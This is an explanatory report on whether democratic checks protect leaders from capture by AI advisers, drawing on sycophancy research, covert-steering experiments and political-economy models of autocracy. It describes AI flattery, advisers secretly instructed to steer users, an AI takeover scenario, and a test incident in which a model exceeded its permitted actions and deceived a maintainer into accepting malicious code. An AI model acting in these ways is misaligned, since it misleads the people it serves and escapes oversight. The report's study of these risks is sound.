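# Do a free press and an opposition protect elected leaders from capture by AI advice?

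## What does it mean for AI advice to capture a leader?

Heads of government have begun to ask AI chatbots about matters of state, sometimes before they ask their own officials. For example, a prime minister might have a morning meeting on fuel prices, but the energy ministry needs until the afternoon to write a briefing. A chatbot gives a well-written answer within seconds, with figures and a recommendation, and the prime minister arrives at the meeting with a view already formed. That view may well be sound, and the chatbot's answer will sometimes be better than the ministry's. The problem arises when the answer is wrong and nobody near the prime minister is in a position to notice.

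The historian Yuval Noah Harari has done most to popularise the argument that an AI could capture a dictator far more easily than an elected leader, because the elected leader also hears from journalists, legislators, judges and rivals. *Epistemic capture* means that a leader depends so heavily on one source for facts and judgment that its errors or slant go unnoticed and shape decisions. The source could be a spy chief or a spouse, but this report considers an *AI adviser*, meaning a chatbot or similar system that a leader or the leader's staff asks for facts, forecasts, options or arguments.

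Capture is different from ordinary error, such as when a minister quotes last year's inflation figure, a reporter points it out, and the ministry issues the right number within hours. Using AI is not in itself capture either. A president who asks a chatbot for the case against a tariff and then has the treasury pick the answer apart gains an argument without losing anything.

One test of capture is to ask who would tell the leader if the advice were wrong, and how soon. A good answer names an office that would correct the error and a date by which it would do so. If a chatbot misjudges next quarter's growth, the statistics agency will publish the real figure within months, which is soon enough to amend a budget. If it misjudges whether a neighbouring state is bluffing, the leader may not find out until the neighbour attacks. The same leader can therefore pass the test on one subject and fail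 it on another. A leader can also fail it while the advice is still good, because dependence on the advice comes before any harm from it.

### Three routes to capture

An AI adviser could capture a leader through flattery. The leader hints at a view, the AI agrees, and the leader mistakes the agreement for independent confirmation. Researchers call an AI's tendency to agree with the person asking *sycophancy*. Capture could also come through steering, where whoever controls the system (its developer, its operator or an intruder) sets it to favour certain conclusions and the leader takes them for neutral advice. Or the AI might pursue aims that nobody gave it, and its advice might serve those aims.

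The evidence for the three is uneven. Flattery is documented, at least among private citizens. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases, collected by the Human Line Project, of people who became highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. One was an accountant who had started by using the chatbot for office tasks.

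Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues demonstrated steering by giving 233 people AI advice on everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that those advisers shifted preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 75% and 87% of participants, depending on the adviser and the kind of decision, still called them helpful. The participants were not ministers, but the helpfulness ratings bear directly on the test above, because most people who received the bad advice could not have raised the alarm themselves.

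An AI capturing a leader for its own ends is still a forecast. The nearest thing to a precedent is an incident from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, described in its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). A model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering (deceiving a person) to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The testers had set the goal, so the incident is some distance from an AI with a political programme, but it does show a model choosing to manipulate a person without approval.

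### How a chatbot produces answers, and why it agrees

A chatbot runs on a *large language model*, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce plausible and helpful replies. The model uses the conversation so far to calculate how likely each possible next word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The user's question is part of the input, so its slant affects the answer. For example, "Why is the fuel tax hurting growth?" presupposes that the tax is hurting growth, unlike "Is the fuel tax hurting growth?" Many products add web search, which supplies better material, but the model still selects and words the reply.

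Raw text prediction makes a poor assistant, so developers add a stage of training on human approval. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score. The developers then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of that last step, in which

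new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

and β stands for how hard the developers push towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user one time in five, every agreeing answer scores one point above every correcting answer, and β is 1. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the model now agrees two times in five. No rater needs to have wanted a flatterer. It is enough that agreeable answers scored a little higher on average.

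Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong guess to factual questions, then had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average, so approval training would encourage sycophancy. On the rest, the corrections scored higher, and selecting for high scores made the model less sycophantic.

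In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) doubt that raters are the main cause of wrongful agreement. In three collections of human comparisons, they found only a weak preference for the more agreeable answer, often in cases where the user was right. The largest effect they measured came when the models were in use. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by about 7 percentage points on average. Without a profile, rates of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, so the choice of model matters far more than the average suggests. Users who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement got wrongful agreement 34.2% of the time, against 14.0% for users who signalled openness.

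Those were synthetic users and test questions, and several of the models are now old. But a head of government's assistant would probably be given a profile of the leader, including their party, programme, past speeches and preferred style of briefing. Ordinary products already work somewhat like this. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published on the blog of CITP, a research centre at Princeton, points out that ChatGPT may remember where a user works and take that into account when the user asks how to vote.

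In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants trusted a sycophantic model more than a non-sycophantic one, rated its answers higher and were more likely to return to it.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Leaders who are neither vain nor careless could also fall for this. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model and found that careful reasoning only partly protects the user.

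In their model a user wants to know whether some statement is true, and she starts out thinking it 50% likely. In each round she voices an opinion, leaning one way or the other in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5, and makes a claim about one of them. With probability π the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, true or false. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

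Each report multiplies her odds by 3/2 in favour of one side. A single report takes her from 50% to 60%, and twelve more reports on one side than on the other take her past 99%. Because her opinion influences the next report, which influences her next opinion, an early lean tends to grow, even though the chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything in particular. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. The rate rose with π, was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and reached one half at π = 1, where the user ends up believing whichever side she happened to lean towards first.

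Two obvious remedies reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The first limits the chatbot to true evidence, but it can still choose which evidence to report. When the user voices the false view, the chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, whereas an impartial chatbot would report such a piece 40% of the time. She hears only facts but still drifts toward the false view. The second remedy is for the user to know that the chatbot may flatter and to estimate how much. This made false certainty much rarer, and heavy flattery was easy to detect, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 false certainty remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The risk remained when both remedies were combined, and for this warier user a flattering chatbot limited to true evidence was more dangerous than one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues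 suspect that this is because selective use of facts is harder to detect than lying.

The simulation's 50-50 start and the strength of its evidence are arbitrary, although Chandra and colleagues report that the pattern does not depend strongly on them. The assumption that matters most for politics is that the user learns everything through the chatbot, with no newspaper, opponent or statistics office. The model therefore describes a captured leader well, but it leaves open how much one outside source would change.

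### How far AI can move opinions

Steering a leader, unlike flattering one, requires changing a view the leader already holds, so it matters how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, with cash prizes for the best. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with the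 AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage came from volume. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the length and pace of human messages, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually had. This is a concern for anyone who takes briefings from AI, because briefings are designed to be dense with claims. But when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They leave for future work whether daily conversations would sustain it.

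Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. They assigned 3,160 people to either an ordinary chatbot or one that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Over eight weeks, the covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that winning someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

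That is reassuring for voters, but it applies poorly to a leader who consults an AI adviser, because the leader is already attentive. A leader who asks for "the strongest case for lifting the cap" is requesting the 21-point conversation. The kind of question probably matters too. The people in the eight-week experiment already had a view and met the counter-arguments in passing, while Sabour's participants wanted help choosing among options, and a hidden slant moved them a great deal. Leaders may be hard to shift on the issues that made their careers, but on a banking rescue or an unfamiliar virus they are closer to Sabour's participants.

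These experiments show how AI can affect paid volunteers who are alone with a screen. None of them tested a head of government, who has staff, opponents and more at stake.

### Correction and veto

On the optimistic view, an elected leader has *checks*, which are institutions outside the leader's control that can contradict or stop the leader. The main ones are the press, the legislature, the courts and rival parties. An official whom the leader can dismiss may also speak up, but is not a check in this sense.

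A check on a leader can work by correction or by veto. *Correction* shows the leader, or the public, that the leader's information is wrong. *Veto* stops or delays a decision, whether or not the leader learns of an error. A newspaper that prints the true cost of a subsidy provides correction, but it has no power to hold up the payment. A court that strikes down an emergency decree because the cabinet skipped a required consultation exercises a veto, but the leader may remain just as sure that the forecast behind the decree was right. Sometimes one institution does both, as when a parliamentary committee has its own analysts rework the government's figures, finds them wrong and refuses the money.

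Correction is the direct remedy for epistemic capture, and there is some evidence that it works on beliefs people got from an AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories to Americans who were unsure about them. The chatbots succeeded, and these participants trusted AI more afterwards than those whom a chatbot had argued out of such a theory. Later corrections reversed the change in belief. However, the researchers already knew what the falsehood was and delivered the correction themselves. A government's critics first have to find the error, which takes information of their own, and then get the correction to a leader who may prefer the chatbot's version. Blocking a policy takes less knowledge, because judges or legislators can do it for reasons unrelated to the facts behind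 the policy. They can therefore limit the harm from bad advice without recognising that it is bad, but the leader still holds the false belief and can consult the same source for the next decision.

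## Why might a dictator be easier to capture than an elected leader?

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari tells Gardels that information in a dictatorship flows to a single hub where one person decides everything, so anyone who wants to control the country has to control only that person. In a democracy, much of the information never reaches the capital, because companies, associations and private citizens make many decisions themselves. Harari points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An AI that advised a dictator would be another such subordinate, more capable than the rest and harder to control.

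*Viral Alarm* (Barmé, 2020) reproduces a conversation from June 2020, before chatbots were common, between Harari and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. Harari imagines the Chinese Communist Party letting an algorithm choose its low-ranking officials. The algorithm tracks all 80 million members, learns from the results and appoints people for reasons that nobody in the party understands. By the time the leaders become alarmed, it has picked everyone below them. Harari says an algorithm would have to win the trust of millions of people to do the same in a democracy, but only of a handful in an authoritarian regime, who already believe that whoever collects all the information knows best.

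His book *Nexus* (2024) applies this to the rulers themselves. SuperSummary's study guide, *Nexus*, quotes him calling dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". A ruler who trusts an AI may become its puppet, but an institution he sets up to supervise the AI could also limit him. In an interview about the book, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says an AI that learned to manipulate the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. In an authoritarian system, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual".

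Harari thinks AI might also help dictators. Soviet planners failed partly because no group of officials could process a whole country's information, and an AI might be able to. But he told Gardels that an AI at the centre would still make mistakes, and that a dictatorship has no mechanism for correcting them.

### Stopping a leader and informing one

Harari's argument treats two claims as one: that checks would stop a captured leader, and that they would correct the leader's mistaken beliefs. His list of American institutions mostly supports the first claim. Congress can refuse money, the Supreme Court can strike down an order, and a governor can decline to cooperate. A senator can filibuster, delaying a bill by refusing to let debate end, and this works equally well whether the president's reasons for the bill are true or false. These are all vetoes. The media are the only item on the list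 whose main role is correction, though companies and campaign groups may do some of it too.

He did tell Gardels that democracies keep "strong self-correcting mechanisms" that identify and repair mistakes made at the centre. But his example is that voters could replace somebody in Washington who made a wrong decision. Such an election corrects the state's policy by removing the leader, who may still believe the bad forecast. Until the election, the leader can act on that forecast wherever nobody else's consent is needed, for instance by recalling an ambassador or threatening a neighbouring country.

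Vetoes and elections go a long way towards addressing the worry that an AI might seize a country through its president. Epistemic capture is a different problem because it concerns what the leader believes. To show that dictators are more exposed to it, Harari would need a reason to think that the people around a dictator tell him less of the truth. Political economists have studied that question for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

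### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe opens his chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) with the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. The Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize for the lyre, and Greek delegates begged him to sing after dinner. Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. Wintrobe argues that a ruler cannot use force or money to find out whether people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. This leads to the *dictator's dilemma*, in which the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him the truth. Wintrobe added that a more powerful dictator therefore has more reason to be afraid.

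Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned the idea into a model in order to see when it holds. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as a crowd that cheers or jeers. People who like the ruler always cheer. People who dislike him cheer anyway with probability q, and q rises with repression. If p is the chance that he was popular before anyone saw the crowd, then

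chance that he is popular, given cheering = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a dictator is popular, and that people always cheer him if he is. In a mild regime, where there is a 10% chance that they would cheer him even if he were unpopular, cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 87%. If there is a 50% chance that they would cheer an unpopular dictator, it rises to 57%. If there is a 90% chance, it rises to only 43%, so he learns almost nothing from the cheering.

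The opposition has watched the same crowd. Suppose it will rise up if it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is above 30%. In the mild regime that chance is 13%, so the opposition stays at home and he is secure without calling out the police. In the middle case it is 43%, and the opposition rises up. He can order a crackdown that may be unnecessary, or trust the cheering and risk losing power. If a crackdown would use up half of what power is worth to him, he does better to take the risk, though he loses power 43% of the time. In the harshest regime the security forces are already on the payroll and a crackdown costs little, so he orders one whatever the crowd does.

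Gehlbach and colleagues interpret the fall of Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Romanian Communist leader, as a gamble of this kind that went wrong. In late 1989 party officials hastily gathered a crowd in central Bucharest to hear him condemn the unrest in another city. The crowd jeered, and video of the event shows his shock. He and his wife were dead within four days.

The model supports Harari less than the anecdote does. Its ruler is uncertain but not deluded, because he knows that cheering is weak evidence of support and plans accordingly. He can also learn more. Gehlbach and colleagues show that partly competitive elections, which reveal some discontent under the regime's control, can ease the dilemma. The dilemma also concerns only whether people support the ruler. A dictator could badly misjudge his own popularity and still have an accurate count of his neighbour's tanks, provided that the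 people who count them are able and willing to report the number.

### Why rulers choose loyal advisers over competent ones

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) argues that a competent vizier (the chief minister of a Muslim ruler, here any powerful subordinate) is a risk because he is good at judging which plotters are likely to succeed. Weak and vulnerable rulers therefore hire mediocre men who will stay loyal. Threats do not solve the problem, because a ruler who does not survive a plot cannot punish the traitor. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the two economists, calls this a "toy model", good for showing roughly how things work but poor for precise forecasts.

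Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, extend the idea into a theory of what they call degenerate autocracy, which follows a ruler over many years. In each period the ruler is either vulnerable or safe and does not know which. She can take a cautious course, which requires some sacrifice, or a risky one, which requires none. She loses power only if she takes the risky course while vulnerable. Before deciding, she can appoint an adviser and choose θ, the probability that the adviser reads the situation correctly, from 1/2 (a coin toss) to 1. She cannot see how much the adviser sympathises with the opposition. An adviser who sees danger might tell her that she is safe, hoping for a reward from her successor.

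A dictator may be better off not appointing the most competent adviser available. Suppose she is vulnerable one time in five. If an adviser who judges correctly 95% of the time (θ = 0.95) sees danger, he can be 83% sure that it is real, so a lie will probably bring her down. An adviser with θ = 0.6 who sees danger can be only 27% sure. If he lies, she will probably survive, and in the model she then finds out what he really saw and withholds his pay. He reports honestly because he is too poorly informed to profit from betrayal, but his poor information also makes his report of little use to her.

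A ruler who crushes the opposition faces fewer challenges in the next period, but she also acquires a reputation for repression. Whoever overthrows her is more likely to have her killed, because they expect that she would repress again if she came back. Since losing power is now more likely to mean death, she cares more about loyalty and appoints a worse adviser. Worse advice leads to more wrong decisions and lowers her chances of survival, which affects her next choices about repression and advisers. Egorov and Sonin stress that she is rational throughout, and ends up in an "informational bubble" through choices that each made sense at the time.

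The same mediocre advisers also handle foreign policy and the economy, so the damage extends beyond the ruler's hold on power. Egorov and Sonin blame disasters ranging from Nicholas II's entry into the First World War to Putin's invasion of Ukraine on inner circles that failed to warn of the consequences. For epistemic capture, this account is more worrying than Harari's scheming courtiers, because a ruler who has purged every likely traitor is still badly advised.

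The theory has weaknesses. A list of famous disasters cannot show how often autocrats decide well, and Egorov and Sonin concede that one can find arguments that made each decision look reasonable beforehand. They also name an exception, Francisco Franco, who brought in competent reformers in Spain in the late 1950s, though they note that a steep fall in repression came first. Their best support comes from studies that use leaders' unexpected deaths to isolate one person's effect on economic growth, which find that unconstrained autocrats do the most harm.

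Elected leaders also like loyal staff, but the spiral in the model begins with what happens to a ruler who loses power. A disloyal expert might make a prime minister lose an election, but most defeated prime ministers can expect a comfortable life afterwards. By the same logic, an elected leader who expects prison after leaving office should feel a stronger pull towards loyalists, so the two kinds of leader differ in degree.

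An AI adviser seems to avoid the problems dictators have with human advisers. It is competent, has no career to make under the next regime, and has no relatives the secret police could arrest. Harari considers the last point a danger to dictators, who cannot discipline software through fear, but Nero lacked an adviser who could not be frightened. If so, rulers with the worst human advisers should be the most tempted to rely on an AI.

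There are two reasons to doubt that it would work. First, Egorov and Sonin observe that a ruler who relies on what someone else privately knows is sharing power with them, because the ruler keeps formal authority while the informant gains real authority. With a chatbot, the informant includes the people who built it and run it, and their sympathies may be as hidden as a vizier's. Second, training on human approval can produce flattery, as tests by Shapira and colleagues suggest, so a chatbot can flatter even a user who has never threatened anyone. Elected leaders have been fairly safe from Nero's problem because their subordinates can resign and talk to a newspaper, but this doesn't protect them from flattery by a chatbot.

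### Evidence that autocrats hear falsehoods

Most writers on the subject cite Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022. According to Egorov and Sonin, he had come to rely over the years on old personal connections instead of professional officials, and had given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion he ignored public and private advice from military and foreign affairs experts unless it fully supported the war. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion*, judge that he had an inaccurate picture of both Ukrainian morale and his own army's strength.

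The case fits the theory well, perhaps too well. Egorov and Sonin call the evidence of botched intelligence anecdotal. In *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), Sonin argues that the Russian imperial tradition was also necessary for the invasion, and that no single model can explain it. In an interview published as Russia.Post's *'Walking a Fine Line'* (2026), the sociologist Konstantin Gaaze sets aside Russia's imperial mindset and Putin's personality, and traces the war to specific decisions, coalitions and disappointed expectations. Bad information is compatible with all of these explanations, but it is hard to say how much of the decision it accounts for. Most outside analysts who reasoned from the costs of war wrongly thought that Putin was bluffing. Their estimates of the costs were about right, but Putin seems to have misjudged them.

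The Great Leap Forward shows the mechanism more plainly, because the false information was numerical. From 1958 to 1962 Mao Zedong tried to force rapid industrial growth on a farming country. Local officials, under pressure to show success, reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state based its share of the grain on those reports. For example, a county that harvested 100 tonnes, reported 200 and owed the state 30% of what it reported would hand over 60 tonnes and have 40 left to eat. An honest report would have left it 70. Farrell and colleagues put the deaths in the famine of 1959 to 1961 at some 30 million, and note that provincial officials' unwillingness to report accurate statistics hid the famine.

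After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China's government built an internet-based system for reporting diseases to Beijing, but it worked only if officials were willing to enter bad news. Farrell and colleagues describe how the Wuhan authorities did not use it when a new virus appeared there in late 2019. Instead, they punished the doctor who first raised the alarm and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings had ended.

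These are single episodes that people remember because they ended badly. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) more systematically compares official growth figures with the light that satellites record at night. When an economy grows, people light more streets, shops and factories, and governments can't edit the satellite images. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) had already shown how to combine the lights with official data, giving the two sources roughly equal weight for countries with poor national accounts.

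Martinez asks how much reported GDP rises when the lights brighten by a given amount. In simplified form,

reported growth = (a + b × degree of autocracy) × growth in night-time light

If all governments reported growth honestly, and light had the same relationship to growth everywhere, b would be zero. Martinez finds that b is positive, which means the same increase in light comes with more reported growth in an autocracy than in a democracy. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy whose economy really grew by 4% a year would report 5.4%. After ten years, its official figures would show that the economy had grown by 69%, when it had really grown by 48%.

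*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, tested whether the gap arises because autocracies use light differently, for example because they have more heavy industry. It checked for differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification, and none of them accounted for the gap. The gap also widens when a government has more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth, before elections, or after the country stops qualifying for foreign aid, which points to lying.

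Martinez's explanation favours the optimistic view of democracy. He told the American broadcaster VOA (2022) that in democracies the media scrutinise the numbers, opposition legislators ask questions and citizens file freedom of information requests, and that these checks are largely absent elsewhere. This is correction in the strict sense, but it is imperfect. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors, who also used satellite lights, find that democracies over-report growth too, and that overstating it by 1% there is associated with a rise of about 0.5% in voters' support for the incumbent.

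A larger difficulty in applying the study to capture is that an inflated growth figure may mislead the public and foreign lenders while the ruler knows the true number. In some countries the ruler probably ordered the exaggeration. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of the research, mentions that Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly admitted that the country's GDP estimates were unreliable. A leader who knows that is not captured by them. But the same summary also notes that the Soviet regime executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their results, which probably made later census-takers less candid. Martinez's 35% is best read as a measure of how much falsehood circulates in a typical autocracy, some of which will reach the ruler.

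### When the machine replaces the informant

A dictator can also use satellite pictures, sensors, phone records and search histories, which don't depend on people daring to tell him the truth, and software can now read them in bulk. Farrell and colleagues explain why this appeals to autocrats. Every government has to find out whether its actions worked. Democracies learn from votes, newspapers and complaints, while autocrats have traditionally made do with petitions, secret opinion surveys and domestic spies. Machine learning, software that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or classify, seems to offer a ruler a way to learn what his subjects think without the political risk of letting them say it.

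Farrell and colleagues object that the data come from the regime itself. Suppose a state trains a program on arrest records to identify likely dissidents. The program flags the groups that the police already arrest most, the police arrest more of them, and the new arrests appear to confirm the prediction. The leader's ideology also determines what the program measures and how officials interpret the results, so his own prejudices are presented to him as findings. Farrell and colleagues quote the technologist Maciej Ceglowski's phrase for this, "money laundering for bias".

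Automation can also destroy honest signals that the regime used to receive. A 2013 study suggested that Chinese censors were slow to delete some online complaints because the leadership learned something useful from them. A program that removes them at once leaves the leadership with less idea of what is wrong. A state that floods its own public debate with propaganda also makes it harder for everyone, including itself, to work out what people believe.

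China's campaign against rural poverty offers a rough test of the theory that dictators are easier to capture. Xi Jinping credited the campaign's success partly to big data and AI. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved people from their village homes into city apartments to improve the statistics, and that uniform numerical targets might have been a mistake. The data had accurately recorded what the officials arranged. But Xi did find out, which counts a little against the theory.

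Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2022, before leaders had chatbots to consult, and their examples are about surveillance and statistics. A chatbot shortens the loop. The regime's assumptions no longer have to pass through the police and the archives before they return, because a ruler who words a question to suit his theory can have the theory back in seconds, with supporting points. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user drifted into false certainty in much the same way, with nobody censoring anything. (Whether a regime's censorship also shapes the text on which its chatbots train is a separate problem.)

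Farrell and colleagues agree with Harari that the central weakness of a dictatorship built around AI is that nothing can correct it when the AI is wrong. They disagree about manipulation. Farrell and colleagues list Harari among those who think AI "favors tyranny" by letting rulers manipulate citizens' emotions, and reply that there is no good evidence for mind control on that scale. Hackenburg and colleagues have since given Harari some support by finding that AI out-argues champion debaters in a single conversation. But that finding falls well short of his claim that manipulating a paranoid Putin would be like "stealing candy from a baby", because paranoid men distrust advisers and some will distrust a machine.

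The more important disagreement is about what goes wrong. Harari fears a takeover, in which the AI gains power and the ruler becomes its puppet. Farrell and colleagues fear delusion, in which the ruler stays in command but becomes surer of himself and more mistaken about the facts, and his subjects and neighbours suffer. Delusion requires much less of the technology. A source that agrees with the ruler is enough if he has silenced the alternatives. The AI doesn't need aims of its own or skill at manipulation.

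Congress, the courts and fifty governors would constrain an AI that tried to rule through a president, even if none of them suspected an AI was involved. To guard against delusion, a country also needs somebody who sees different information and is free to talk about it. Farrell and colleagues think democracies have such people because bias there is visible to those it hurts. For example, when hiring software turns down applicants from one racial group, the applicants notice, protest and have some chance of redress.

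A free press and an opposition work best at correcting errors that harm a country's own citizens. No voter can tell from daily life that the government has misjudged a foreign army's morale or the price of an occupation. Democratic governments can be badly wrong about such things, as Egorov and Sonin acknowledge in discussing the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The press and the opposition can correct a leader on these matters only if they have found out the facts for themselves before the leader gives the order.

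## Do dictators have protections that elected leaders lack?

Autocrats developed defences against courtiers and spies long before chatbots existed, and some of these might work against an AI adviser. They rarely trust one informant, and they often pay for accurate reports that they forbid anyone to publish. A few can also dictate how their country's chatbots behave.

### Rival spies

Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria from 1971 to 2000, kept four main intelligence agencies, which watched one another as well as the population. In such a system, an agency that conceals a plot risks having a rival report it and take the credit, which makes the ruler less dependent on any one agency. An AI adviser would also face scrutiny, because a spy chief who lost influence to it would have a personal reason to collect its mistakes and show them to the ruler.

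Joseph Stalin had several intelligence services in 1941, and they gave him accurate warnings. Richard Sorge, a military intelligence agent in Tokyo, warned of a German attack. On 17 June the head of state security forwarded a similar warning from a source inside the German air force, and Stalin wrote on it that the source was a disinformer. Germany invaded five days later. But in March the head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, had told Stalin what he wanted to hear, that reports of a coming war were probably disinformation. Stalin's police had shot several of Golikov's predecessors. Rival agencies compete for the ruler's favour, and once they know his opinion, the safest way to win it is to agree with him.

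Greitens (2016), in *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines and finds another drawback. Rulers who fear a coup split their security services so that none is strong enough to overthrow them, but the divided services gather worse intelligence and use more violence. The services also cover a narrow range of subjects. Four spy agencies can contradict a chatbot about a general's loyalty, but probably none has its own forecast of the grain harvest.

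Distrust of people can also make a machine more attractive. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes the purge of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Five of the six members Xi appointed in 2022 are gone, including the last two with substantial operational experience. Meanwhile, the army is buying AI systems to support decisions. Lim interprets both developments as signs that Xi does not trust his commanders and hopes machines can make up for them.

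Some of those systems depend on readiness reports, logistics figures and personnel records, which frightened officers write. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a motive to report that his unit is ready, and the software will treat his report as fact. Systems that work from sensors, such as those that track submarines, mostly avoid this problem. Lim searched some 57,000 articles on AI, command and party control in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. More than a hundred discussed AI and data integrity together, but none connected false reports to fear of purges. Lim concedes that this cannot show whether officers fail to see the problem or are unable to write about it in the paper.

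*China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu Zhen, 2026) reports a *PLA Daily* article warning that AI could distort assessments to support choices a commander had already made. Chinese officers have therefore at least heard of the danger, and their newspaper keeps insisting that a human commander must decide.

### Private truth and public censorship

Chinese leaders read news reports that the public never sees. Reporters at Xinhua, the state news agency, write these *neican*, or internal reference reports, on matters such as protests, accidents and corruption, and an official's rank determines which ones he may read. Leaders also learn from citizens' petitions and secret opinion polls. As Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, such regimes want to know what the public thinks but don't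 want the public to know it too.

Some regimes even allow newspapers to criticise. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) models a government that wants journalists to expose corrupt local officials but fears that too many such stories would encourage an uprising. In the model, the government does best by censoring more when the country is tense. Suppose there are ten scandals in a calm year and forty in a tense one, and the censors allow eight stories each year. Readers cannot tell the two years apart, but the censors can, because they have seen all the scandals.

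Egorov and Sonin made a related argument with Sergei Guriev in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). A dictator without oil needs competent bureaucrats, and free media help him find out which ones are failing. A dictator with oil can tolerate bad bureaucrats, so he gains less from a free press. In their data, media are less free in countries with more oil, especially under dictatorships, as the argument predicts. If they are right, oil-rich dictators have the least protection of this kind.

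These channels do correct errors, but mostly those of subordinates. A local reporter may expose a mayor who invents growth figures, but would take a much greater risk by writing, even in a classified bulletin, that the ruler is wrong about a neighbouring country. Xinhua was producing internal bulletins during the Great Leap Forward, but they did not prevent the famine. The party had recently punished hundreds of thousands of people for criticism, much of which it had invited. Petitions have a similar weakness. Local officials sent staff to intercept residents taking complaints to Beijing, because such complaints hurt the officials' careers.

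An internal report is also read only by the ruler, and its author cannot publish it if the ruler ignores it. A prime minister can ignore a newspaper story too, but voters and legislators will have read it.

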